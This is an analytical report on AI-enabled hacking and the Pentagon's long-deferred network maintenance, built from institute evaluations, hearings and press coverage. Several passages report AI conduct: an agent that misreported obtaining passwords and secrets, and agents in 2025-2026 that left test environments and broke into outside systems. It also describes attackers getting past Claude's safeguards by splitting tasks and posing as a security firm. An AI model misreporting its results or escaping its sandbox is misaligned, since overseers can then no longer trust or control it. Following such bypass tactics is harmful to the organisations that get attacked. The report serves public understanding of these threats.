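The AI Security Institute's first simulation, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from initial exploration to complete takeover. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model completed an average of 22 steps across ten attempts. A newer version did better in May and also finished Cooling Tower, a simulation the earlier version had failed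 to complete.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the rate of improvement from a separate set of shorter tasks. The institute rates each task by how long a human expert would take, then calculates the longest task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this task length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than the trend predicted. The estimate is uncertain because the institute had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them.

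The institute later built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way through. On 1 December 2026, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run (AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)).

| Simulated network | Results published | Model | Complete takeovers |
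|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 attempts |

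GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest takeover of Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But no security team was watching the network, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. OpenAI's safeguards were also off, so a member of the public using the same model should not get the same result.

The two earlier simulations were easier than a real attack in similar ways. The model began with access to the network, no defenders tried to stop it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. DCDC has people watching for intruders, but a neglected part of the Defense Department network might still resemble the simulations if nobody is monitoring it closely.

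*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, gives some idea of how the models perform against better defenses. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every simulated network attack in the evaluation, but averaged only 52 percent on tests of evasion, barely above its predecessor's 51 percent. It had no successful attacks against fully hardened (thoroughly protected) targets.

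OpenAI's own assessment sounds more alarming. As OpenAI defined it in August 2026, the company's "Critical" threshold covers a model that can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or one that, given only a general goal, can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. OpenAI later said that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold, according to OODA Loop. This is hard to reconcile with Irregular's result unless the two companies mean different things by "hardened".

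### Attacks outside the laboratory

The best-documented cases of attackers using AI for most of the work date from 2025, before any of these models existed. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to break into systems, steal data and extort money from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and government bodies. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

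In November 2025 Anthropic described a larger campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers directed the same agent at about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They got past its safeguards by dividing the attack into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. Only a few of the attempts succeeded. The agent sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or secret information that was actually public.

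Anthropic was the only source for most of these details, and some outside researchers complained that it had published too little technical evidence for others to check them. Its account shows an AI agent getting into real organizations rather than simulated ones. It is weaker evidence for Stanton's particular concern, because the hackers relied mostly on common, publicly available tools, and Anthropic did not describe the agent combining minor flaws in a way that human experts would have missed.

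According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their agents had left test environments and broken into outside systems, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

Officials had not seen a general surge in attacks by then. In September Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that cyberattacks had not risen comparably. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that in early November British officials still saw no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. Attackers may have lacked access to the best models, or may have been using them unnoticed. Or a lack of exploits may never have been the main thing holding them back.

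### Can defenders use the tools first?

Defenders can run the same searches on their own software, and the companies have tried to give them a head start. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with selected technology companies and other organizations through Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software before similar models became common. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-days, in the broad sense of previously unknown vulnerabilities, in major operating systems, browsers and other software. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer requests, because ordinary models had often refused legitimate security work.

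The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had already shown in 2025 that automated repair was possible. In the final of a two-year contest, competitors' AI systems found 54 flaws the organizers had planted in real software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software.

The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using AI models to look for configuration errors in a test copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Linux developers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month in the fall of 2026, which British officials presented as a sign that AI was speeding up repairs.

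Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare it with fuzzers, programs that feed other software huge amounts of random input to see whether it breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security experts had feared, but developers now routinely use them to find mistakes. Carlini and colleagues also warn that the transition may be "tumultuous". When they wrote in April 2026, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

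Until an organization like the Defense Department installs a new patch, it may be in more danger than before, because attackers can use the patch to learn where to look. A company that installs patches automatically benefits from a thousand new ones, but they could add a thousand items to the depot's backlog.

Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, Martin reported. An attacker whose AI agent crashes a machine can try another, but a defender whose agent crashes one has caused the kind of outage that Stanton fears for soldiers in combat.

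The head start may also be short. Many capable models are "open-weight", so anyone can download them, run them privately and remove their safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that such models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It compared them with closed models from before Mythos Preview, so the lag behind the newest models could be longer.

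Safeguards on closed models help, but they don't stop every forbidden request. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on, the filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts to write exploits in response to ordinary requests. Determined users, however, try to trick the models. OpenAI reports that in its tests of such tricks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

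### Were the old systems already open?

Neglected systems were arguably unsafe before AI. The intruders of 1998 didn't need it to exploit a flaw that Sun had already patched, and the Pentagon's own testers had taken control of weapons with simple tools. Hive Security, citing Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, reports that attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31 percent of cases, more than by any other method. Axios reports that most attacks target known flaws that the victim has not patched. This presumably refers only to attacks that use a software flaw, since the Verizon figure implies that most breaches begin another way.

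The British government largely accepts this argument. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that the danger had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and use long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed, a complaint very close to Stanton's. After testing Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute gave the familiar advice to install updates, control who has access, configure systems securely and keep good logs.

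If old systems were already open to ordinary attackers, AI mainly increases the number of people who can attack them and the number of systems each attacker can examine. That is a big change for criminals with little training. Russia and China gain less in skill because they already have expert hackers, but those experts' time was limited. A hostile state that once had to choose a few of the Department's 15,000 networks to study closely could now have software search many more, including the one with the depot's server.

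## What officials told Congress and industry, March to August 2026

On 24 March 2026, shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity questioned Davies and Stanton about the Department's networks. Before either witness spoke, the subcommittee's chair, South Dakota Republican Mike Rounds, raised the backlog. He said that defense IT budgets had "long served as the bill payer", meaning that the Department cut them to cover more urgent needs. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, he called the result a technical debt problem "of historic proportions" in both hardware and software, and said that adversaries were exploiting it. He wanted the Department to patch its existing systems while it built better ones.

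Jacky Rosen of Nevada, the senior Democrat, also wanted the Department to deal with its backlog of technical debt, and suggested that Stanton could explain the practical effects. She complained that the Department had not been "particularly timely or forthcoming" with information. She said there was a "trust deficit" but thought it could be fixed. The president's budget request was already nearly two months late, which left the senators little time to study it. Without knowing the size of the backlog, they would also struggle to judge whether the request was enough to reduce it.

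Rounds asked where the Department stood on modernizing its networks and whether troops could rely on them under attack. Stanton described new undersea cables, faster land fiber and satellite links, and said that forces always had another route for their data if one failed. He explained well how the networks would survive a cut cable, but did not say how many machines lacked patches. Nobody pressed him on this during the open session, which lasted about 45 minutes. The senators may have learned more in the classified session that followed.

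### Davies's four-part plan

Davies presented a plan to unify the Department's IT and cybersecurity programs under her office. She said it would reduce technical debt and wasteful spending, and divided it into four "pillars":

| Pillar | Main work |
|---|---|
| Enduring digital foundation | Cables, fiber, satellite links, 5G, data centers and cloud computing |
| Agile digital capabilities | Faster software delivery, common ways of organizing data, and modernizing or retiring old business systems |
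| Cybersecurity | Continuous monitoring in place of checklists, wider use of zero trust, and simpler security approvals |
| Skills and partnerships | Clearer responsibilities, better recruitment and pay, new training, and work with allies |

The plan would reduce the backlog partly by replacing or retiring the systems that need the most upkeep. In her opening statement, Davies gave no deadline or cost for any of this and did not say how much technical debt there was.

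She was more specific about the Risk Management Framework, the security approval process that Arrington had criticized in 2025, calling it "broken", "fragmented" and "static".

Davies called the framework "static" because an assessment captures a system at one moment. If the supply depot's server passes in January, its approval doesn't show whether administrators installed the patches that came out in February. The framework is fragmented because organizations have trouble reusing each other's work. A second depot that wants the same ordering program should be able to "inherit" the first depot's test results, but she said people found this very difficult. Presumably many repeat the tests.

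Davies wanted to scan code automatically and keep test results in shared, up-to-date collections. The Department's new chief information security officer, whom the president had appointed a few weeks earlier, would lead the work. Rosen supported faster approvals but warned that bad code could spread across the Department's systems before anyone caught it, and Davies agreed. When many organizations rely on one assessment, any mistake in it affects all of them.

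### Stanton's testimony and his later warning

Stanton told the senators that his organizations were in "a perpetual state of continuous modernization". He said new technology such as AI, commercial satellite communications and mobile data centers arrived at industry's pace, and the military had to absorb it quickly.

In his written statement, Stanton said DISA had moved more than 40,000 users and 300 sites to DODNet, the merged network for the smaller defense agencies. He expected all eleven agencies in the project to meet the fiscal 2027 deadline for zero trust. DISA was also planning CommandNet, a similar network for military headquarters, and a network for sharing information up to the secret level with allies. He said the allied network would have its first working version by January 2027.

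Stanton argued that a common design would replace "an immense and varied attack surface" with one environment that DCDC could protect more easily. An attack surface is all the places where an intruder might get in. Progress on DODNet was small compared with the whole network, which has about four million computers.

Stanton did not mention deferred maintenance or a patch backlog, either in writing or in the open hearing. He presented AI as a help to defenders, for example in spotting previously unknown malware at internet gateways. He did not warn that attackers could use it to combine minor flaws.

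Less than six months later, he said that the military had "postponed and deferred" the upkeep of its systems for three decades, according to DefenseScoop. The two statements can both be true, since a depot can receive a new satellite link while its server runs an unsupported operating system. "Continuous modernization" had also been a slogan before it was used to describe the state of the networks. In testimony in 2025, Stanton listed it as one of four standing priorities for DISA and DCDC, alongside readiness, "campaigning" against adversaries and "establishing lethality".

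Still, the account senators heard in public was much more reassuring than the one Stanton gave the September audience. Rounds had just described the technical debt, and Rosen had invited Stanton to discuss it. Stanton had been running the networks for about 17 months, so he presumably knew that organizations were putting off upgrades. He may have been reluctant to publicize weaknesses during a war, or to criticize the Department in front of the people who fund it. He may also have concluded afterwards, because of Mythos Preview, that the old flaws mattered more than he had thought.

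In his March testimony, Stanton also described how DCDC decides what to defend first. It traces the systems and data that a military task, such as a call for artillery fire, depends on, and concentrates its defenses there. This makes sense when defenders are scarce, but an attacker who can chain minor flaws may start on a machine that seems unrelated to artillery. Zero trust should make it harder to move from that machine to the important ones, so Stanton's approach depends heavily on DISA and the services finishing their zero trust work.

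### Speeches to contractors and the Army's cyber community

By June, Stanton was talking about AI as a threat. In a keynote on 2 June at TechNet Cyber, a conference in Baltimore, he again listed continuous modernization among his priorities, according to Edwards (2026), in *Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton Outlines 4 Priorities to Strengthen DOW-Industry Collaboration*. At a roundtable there, he said that companies were using the most advanced AI models to find vulnerabilities at an unprecedented pace. He said that once someone exposes a flaw, defenders are in a "race condition" against adversaries who will try to use it in an attack. In programming, the term means a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, and Stanton was applying it to patches and attacks.

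Most of his remarks concerned the contractors who supply and run much of the network. He told them, "You are on the team", because troops depend on their systems and staff. GovCIO Media's *DISA Chief Signals New Approach to Industry Accountability* reports that he wanted contractors to train their people to his standard for operating the whole network, not just their company's product. He also wanted contracts to state clearly what performance he expected and who was accountable for it. He admitted this would not be easy and would require new contract language.

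Contracts affect the backlog because a company that has agreed only to deliver a product may have no duty to keep it patched. Responsibility can be unclear even for a known flaw, as in the weapons program that blamed a contractor for its unrepaired flaws. Stanton's proposal would help with new contracts, but the Department would have to renegotiate many existing ones and would probably have to pay more for them.

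On 20 August Stanton spoke at TechNet Augusta in Georgia, at the Army cyber center he used to lead. He urged the military to stop treating its networks as static IT and to command them as weapon systems, according to Alliance for Fort Gordon's *DISA director at TechNet Augusta* (2026). He had made the comparison for at least a year, and Rounds had also called the networks a weapon system in March. Jamison (2026) reported in *Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton Calls for Standardized Joint Force Networks* that Stanton used the comparison in Augusta to argue that commanders should have to account for the operational risk of their unpatched systems.

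Stanton also pointed out that leaving one system unpatched can put other parts of the network at risk. If the depot's commander has to answer for the danger that an unpatched server poses to other commands, he or she has less reason to refuse to switch it off for an upgrade. But this accountability works only for systems the commander can change. A geographic combatant command controls about a tenth of the network it relies on, so its commander could have to answer for machines that belong to someone else.

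Much of the speech was about standard designs. Stanton compared a good network to Lego, whose blocks fit together because they all connect the same way. If a network is made up of "bespoke, unique solutions that you can't see", he said, nobody can predict the wider effects of a change or limit the risk. AFCEA's *DISA's Stanton* quotes him saying that it was a matter of "when, not if" an enemy would use AI agents against the military's networks, and that defenders would not have time to sort out incompatible data during the attack.

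Standard designs would make patches much easier to test and install, but they would also give many machines the same flaws, so an exploit that worked on one would probably work on the others. That trade seems acceptable only if the Department installs patches quickly instead of continuing to defer them. The Lego network was still some way off. Stanton said that an Army headquarters using the service's new command system should be able to "snap in" to the network of any regional command, but "it doesn't do that right now".

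A week after the speech, DISA published another notice asking companies for information on moving the combatant commands' everyday computing to DODNet. *DISA issues additional notice to industry for massive migration of combatant commands* (Harper, 2026) gives the deadline for the move as the end of fiscal 2028. Even if DISA met that deadline, it would be supporting some of the old arrangements for about two more years.

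### The dispute with Anthropic

While Stanton was warning about AI models that find flaws, the Department was trying to remove products made by one of the field's leading companies. In January 2026 Hegseth had told officials to write AI contracts that allowed "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, meaning that its presence in the Department's systems could endanger national security. Three days later Davies gave the Department 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

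The order came up at the March hearing. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the full committee, asked Davies whether the military was using Claude in its operations against Iran. She avoided details but said "the use of the system is active right now", which was partly why the order allowed time to remove it and included a process for exceptions. Reed thought it odd to keep using something the Department considered a risk. Davies replied that it would not interfere with its forces' success. She said the Department had arranged its data to work with several companies' models, but she did not know what replacing Claude would cost.

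Rounds noted that other suppliers also had Anthropic's technology in their products, and asked whether there was still room to negotiate. Davies left that question to the Department's lawyers. Reed and Rounds said the committee had not received the formal notification the law required, which should have explained the risk and the milder measures the Department had considered. Davies maintained that the Department had followed the law.

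When Mythos Preview appeared in April, the Department badly wanted to use it but had already banned its maker. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, got permission to use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test the defenses of the military's own networks and look for weaknesses in foreign ones. Senior officials at the agency argued that finding and patching the Pentagon's vulnerabilities would be far harder without the model, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. Claude remained off limits for writing code or analyzing intelligence.

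In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software they used for weapons and control systems by 1 September, or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove anything for now. A Pentagon official described the pause as temporary. Officials said in August that nearly all the military systems that had used Claude had switched to other companies' models.

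The ban probably did less damage to network defense than the argument over it suggests. The exception for Mythos preserved the use that mattered most for finding old flaws, and the Department had other suppliers. One official said the Department had put a version of Google's Gemini into service within four days of its commercial release. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had come fairly close to Mythos Preview in Wang and colleagues' tests of writing exploits. But someone had to find every system that used Claude, replace the model and check that everything still worked, which added work on networks whose maintenance was already overdue.

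The courts have since divided over the ban. Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation under one of them, ruling that it was unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the Department's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks the Department considered authorized. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work, according to Huamani's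 *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

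## What Stanton said on 10 September 2026, and how it was retold

Three weeks after his Augusta speech, Stanton addressed the Billington CyberSecurity Summit, an annual conference in Washington. This year's theme was "Reducing Risk in An Age of AI-Enabled Threats". The organizers and MeriTalk had surveyed federal cybersecurity staff for the event, and 90 percent said that attackers were adopting AI faster than defenders. Two technology companies with an interest in the result paid for the survey, but it suggests that Stanton's audience needed little persuading. The day before he spoke, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case of one of its agents hacking an outside organization.

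Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, made a similar point at the summit the same day, saying that AI had exposed long-standing problems in cybersecurity rather than created new ones. CyberScoop quoted him as saying that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure".

### Readiness for tanks and for networks

Stanton said everyone in the armed forces understands what it means for a tank, an aircraft or a ship to be ready, according to DefenseScoop. But "for some reason", he said, the Pentagon had not thought of its network and data as a weapon system over the past three decades, and so had put off their upkeep. He promised "no more" of this and said operators could not keep deferring patches or new versions of operating systems.

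Stanton had called the network a weapon system before, mainly to convey its importance. In September he used the comparison to explain a failure.

The comparison fits some kinds of maintenance better than others. A tank wears out through use, and its crew can roughly predict when it will need new tracks. Software instead needs repair when somebody discovers a flaw, so the amount of maintenance depends partly on how hard other people look for flaws. If AI helps them find flaws faster, the supply depot's server will need more upkeep than it did last year, even if nobody at the depot has changed anything.

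Stanton applied the same idea to the people who run the networks. He said initial training was "necessary but insufficient", and that staff should periodically return to "the range", a practice network where people can rehearse attacks and repairs without endangering a real one, to show that they could still do their jobs. He also wanted service members to train there whenever the Department deployed something new, so that commanders could be confident that their people could carry out orders. For this to work, the systems have to be alike. Network operators who move to another unit may find equipment they have never seen, whereas tank drivers who move find much the same tank.

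The two trade publications that covered the speech quote one important phrase differently. DefenseScoop reported that Stanton said the military had deferred maintenance "to our potential peril", while MeriTalk has "to our detriment". MeriTalk's wording means that harm has already happened, while DefenseScoop's means only that it could. Stanton may have made the point twice in different words, or one of the reporters may have misheard him. The Washington Post later also used "potential peril", which makes that wording more likely.

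MeriTalk's report is calmer in other ways. It describes a sensible plan for maintenance and training, and a remark that AI had brought the field to "a transformational moment". It does not mention minor flaws, zero-days or AI agents, so most of the alarming detail from the speech comes from DefenseScoop's report.

### Small flaws, zero-days and static defenses

As an infantryman, Stanton had learned to think about the gaps in a defensive position, and he compared a hacker to a ground force looking for a way in. He wanted network defenders to adopt a "maneuverist" mindset. Maneuver warfare means moving quickly to where the enemy is weak instead of attacking where he is strong. ExecutiveGov reported that in August Stanton had also urged cyber forces to treat networks as a place to maneuver, with the urgency of a physical battle.

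Stanton said AI could now chain together "relatively seemingly insignificant" flaws to "achieve effects", which is military language for getting a result the attacker wants, such as stealing data or shutting down a system. If a defender repairs only the critical vulnerabilities, a good attacker will look for a way in through the lesser ones. DefenseScoop did not report that he gave an example, but Mythos Preview's attacks on Linux some months earlier support his claim reasonably well.

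His next claim received the most attention. The number of zero-days had multiplied "by a factor of ten, a changed order of magnitude", he said, and "that's what we're up against currently". The term "zero day" appears only in DefenseScoop's paraphrase, so his exact words for what had multiplied are uncertain. DefenseScoop also did not report who counted them, over what period, or which sense of "zero-day" he meant.

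Even if the tenfold figure is right, it supports the case for maintenance only indirectly, because maintenance can't fix a flaw until the software's maker issues a patch. Suppose the depot just keeps up, repairing 40 flaws a month as 40 new ones arrive. If 400 arrive instead, and the makers patch them all, its backlog grows by 360 a month.

Stanton also said that "static defenses" would not work in an era of cyber warfare with AI. He presumably meant defenses that stay the same until someone changes them, like a firewall with a fixed list of addresses to block. An AI agent blocked by such a firewall can try another route within seconds, and keep trying, while the list stays the same.

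Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Standard protections stopped most of the AI-written exploits in Wang and colleagues' tests, even though those protections do not adapt to an attacker. Fixed protections still help a lot if they are up to date, which is Stanton's own argument for maintenance. A claim that static defenses are not enough would have been easier to defend.

### No agent without an operator who understands it

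Stanton said that the military must automate more of its cyber work, but that anyone who wants to use an agent on the network has to know what the agent is doing. To test this, he would ask whether they can code and whether they understand "sequence, selection and iteration", the basic elements of any program, which mean carrying out steps in order, choosing between them and repeating them. He also asked about ports, the numbered channels through which a computer sends and receives different kinds of traffic, and protocols, the rules that the traffic follows. He said that people who answer no will not be "unleashing an agent on a network for which I'm responsible".

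His reason was the danger of cutting off an infantryman's radio. The radio he mentioned was "software-defined", meaning that software does much of the work that circuits do in an older radio. This makes it easier to update and to break remotely.

Stanton wanted operators to anticipate an agent's "third-order" effects, the consequences of its consequences. At the depot, an agent might close a port on the server because the traffic looks suspicious. The accounting office then doesn't receive the file it needs every night. It can't confirm the order, so it doesn't pay a supplier, who holds back the next shipment of parts. Closing the port might be a good security decision for the server, and there would be no reason for the agent to have information about the supplier.

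He suggested that "digital twins" could help. These are software copies of real systems, on which operators can test a change before making it. But a twin can only be as accurate as its builders' knowledge of the original. If nobody has written down that the accounting office depends on the nightly file, the twin will probably omit that dependency, and the test will wrongly show that closing the port is safe. This is another reason for Stanton to want standard networks. According to Harper, he called for them again in November, saying the military would otherwise be unable to move fast enough.

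DefenseScoop's account leaves it unclear how much understanding Stanton requires. He might mean that operators must study an agent thoroughly and then let it work by itself. The agent could then act quickly, but even the makers of a modern AI model cannot fully predict what it will do in a new situation. Or he might mean that a person must understand each change before the agent makes it, as his remark that he could not accept a configuration change "that I don't understand" suggests. This would be safer for the soldier but would bring back much of the delay that automation is supposed to remove. A sensible compromise might be to let agents act freely on an office printer and require approval for anything that carries a combat unit's traffic, though DefenseScoop did not report that he proposed one.

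### How the claims fit together

Stanton's claims form a single argument. The Department did not maintain its networks the way it maintains its weapons, so it left many minor flaws unrepaired. AI lets attackers combine those flaws, and new ones are appearing faster. Static defenses cannot cope, so the Department must automate. It can do that safely only if well-trained people run standard systems that they understand.

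In the two trade reports, Stanton supports his warning mostly with analogies and his own authority. Neither report mentions a case of an intruder chaining minor flaws to get into a Pentagon network, the number of unpatched machines, or the source of the factor of ten. The infantryman with the radio seems to be hypothetical. Stanton may well have had classified evidence, and he could not have listed the Department's weak points in front of an audience. He also spoke against his own interest to some extent, because he runs one of the organizations responsible for the upkeep, and officials who admit failures are usually more believable. But describing a great danger also strengthens an official's case for more money and authority.

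Other evidence has to fill the gaps in Stanton's argument, and it supports some steps better than others. GAO's reviews and the Navy's payments for expired software show that organizations in the Department did put off repairs. Laboratory tests show that AI can chain flaws. The evidence is weakest for the claim that the particular flaws left in the Department's networks can be combined into serious attacks. This is plausible, given the number of machines and the age of some of the software, but Stanton did not publicly demonstrate it, and outsiders cannot check it.

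### The Washington Post's article

The speech got little notice outside the trade press until 17 September, when the Washington Post published an article about it. According to Raw Story's summary, the most detailed of several, the Post set Stanton's warning beside the ongoing argument in Washington about whether to slow AI development. Cybersecurity specialists said the more immediate danger was in the Pentagon's own networks.

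One of them was Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called modernizing the networks "a pretty urgent priority". He warned that adversaries could use the gap to steal military data and disrupt American defenses. Horowitz blamed the neglect largely on money, while Stanton, as the trade press reported him, described something closer to a habitual way of thinking.

If the trouble is mainly money, Congress and the people who write the Department's budget have to solve it, but commanders can begin to correct a bad habit themselves by ordering their staff to install patches and asking about the ones they have missed. Both explanations are probably true, since an organization that doesn't think of a server as a weapon is unlikely to push for money to maintain it. In March, Senator Rounds had made much the same complaint as Horowitz.

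Nicholas Leiserson, of the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, said that joining small flaws into a large breach used to take an elite hacker, but that with AI tools "you don't need to be a math genius." This goes a little further than Stanton, who talked about what AI made possible but not about how skilled its users had to be. The overnight exploit by Anthropic's untrained engineers supports Leiserson, although they had a model that the public could not use. His point probably matters less for the Pentagon, which already faced expert hackers, than for a hospital or a town government, which a foreign intelligence service would seldom have bothered to attack.

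Apart from these interviews, Raw Story's summary relies mainly on GAO's 2025 review of 24 IT programs. Raw Story also reported that the Pentagon was seeking proposals for Project Griffin, a pilot program to build defensive AI agents, and had not responded to a request for comment. The Pentagon therefore seems to have passed up an early chance to explain what had risen tenfold.

### What changed in the retellings

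Other outlets repeated the Post's story within hours. About three hours after Raw Story's summary, the Israeli news channel i24NEWS published *30 Years of Neglect* (2026). Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, sent out its own version from New York, *Yapay zekanın ilerlemesiyle Pentagon'un eskiyen dijital altyapısının ulusal güvenlik riski oluşturduğu iddiası*, whose title presents the risk to national security as an allegation. Мамаев (2026) summarized the story for Vesti, the news service of Russian state television, in *На Западе заявили, что Пентагон годами откладывал обновление компьютерных сетей* ("In the West they said that the Pentagon had put off updating its computer networks for years"). By the afternoon in Washington, the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва had also posted a few sentences, in *WP* (2026).

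All of them credited the Post, although DefenseScoop's report of the speech had been online for a week. Two details changed repeatedly:

| Outlet | Stanton's position | What rose tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| DefenseScoop | Commander of the Pentagon's cyber defense command and director of DISA | Zero-days |
| Raw Story | Leader of the Army's cyber defense command | Vulnerabilities across the Pentagon's networks, because of AI |
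| i24NEWS | Commander of the US Army Cyber Defense Command | Vulnerabilities in cybersecurity, as a prediction |
| Anadolu Ajansı | Director of DISA and the Department's cyber defense commander | Vulnerabilities in cybersecurity |
| Мамаев | Head of the US army's cyber command | Vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's cybersecurity systems, because of AI |
| Говорит Москва | Head of Cyber Command | Vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's internet security systems |

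None of the five later versions says that zero-days rose tenfold. The Post may have used a more general word that the others copied, but the summaries don't show whether it did.

Raw Story's wording changes the meaning. A tenfold rise in zero-days would mean that researchers and attackers are finding far more flaws in the world's software, some of which runs on Pentagon machines. A tenfold rise "across the Pentagon's aging computer networks" suggests that someone inspected those networks and found ten times as many flaws as in an earlier inspection. DefenseScoop reported no such finding. Raw Story also wrote that AI had "caused" the rise, which is misleading because AI mostly finds flaws that already existed, like the old one in OpenBSD.

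i24NEWS turned a statement about the present into a forecast, reporting that a Pentagon agency had "predicted a 10X increase". Stanton had said "currently". A reader of the Israeli version might suppose that the Department still had time to prepare, and nobody can check a prediction against this year's figures. i24NEWS also described zero-days as disruptive intrusions that require immediate intervention. That confuses the flaw with an attack that uses it.

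Stanton's own words changed too. i24NEWS quoted him as talking about postponing the "maintenance and care" of systems and then saying "This ends now." He almost certainly did not use those English words. i24NEWS also publishes in Hebrew, French and Arabic, so somebody may have translated the quotation into another language and back. Anadolu Ajansı translated the military term "sustainment" as the Turkish word for sustainability, which might make a reader think of energy use instead of repairs.

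Stanton's command is a joint one, as he had told the Senate in March, and covers the whole Department. Putting him in charge of an Army command is an understandable mistake, because he is an Army officer, but it makes the backlog look like one service's problem. The Russian phrase may be loose usage, since Russians often say "the US army" to mean all the American armed forces. Говорит Москва called him the head of Cyber Command, a post his superior holds.

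Only Anadolu Ajansı mentioned that Stanton also directs DISA, an agency that builds and runs many of the networks whose upkeep he was criticizing. Without that fact, his "we have postponed" would sound to readers of the other retellings like a complaint about somebody else.

It is unclear who first said that the Department had shortchanged its networks to pay for advanced weapons. Raw Story attributed the claim to Stanton, but neither trade publication reported it. In DefenseScoop's account, he says the military properly maintains its tanks, aircraft and ships, but doesn't say that they were funded at the networks' expense. i24NEWS credited the claim to the Post's report, so it may have been the newspaper's own conclusion, or Horowitz's. Stanton may also have made the remark and the trade reporters left it out.

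Anadolu Ajansı reported Stanton's job and his figure more carefully than the other foreign outlets did, but it left out how the attacks work, including chaining and agents. It also did not name Horowitz or Leiserson. It gave more space to the wider argument about AI, including the resignation of an Anthropic researcher and the White House's rejection of calls for a slowdown.

The Russian versions left out that argument and the outside experts. They kept the long neglect, the money spent on weapons instead and the tenfold rise, all of which make the Pentagon look weak. These claims were all in the Post's story in some form, but Говорит Москва changed the period, writing that the money had gone to advanced weapons "in recent years". Мамаев kept a detail missing from Raw Story's summary, that updating the systems would take "significant time". He then reminded readers of a Vesti item from three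 days earlier about "chaos" in the Pentagon under Hegseth, who had been defense secretary for less than two years of the three-decade failure Stanton described.

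## Whether vulnerabilities have risen tenfold

Stanton's "factor of ten" could refer to at least four quantities, and a tenfold rise in one would not imply the same rise in the others.

| Quantity | What a tenfold rise would mean | Who could count it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that exist | The world's software contains ten times as many mistakes | Nobody |
| Flaws discovered | People and AI models are finding ten times as many in a given period | Anyone, roughly, from public records |
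| Flaws exploited before a fix | Attackers are using ten times as many zero-days | Security researchers, for the attacks they detect |
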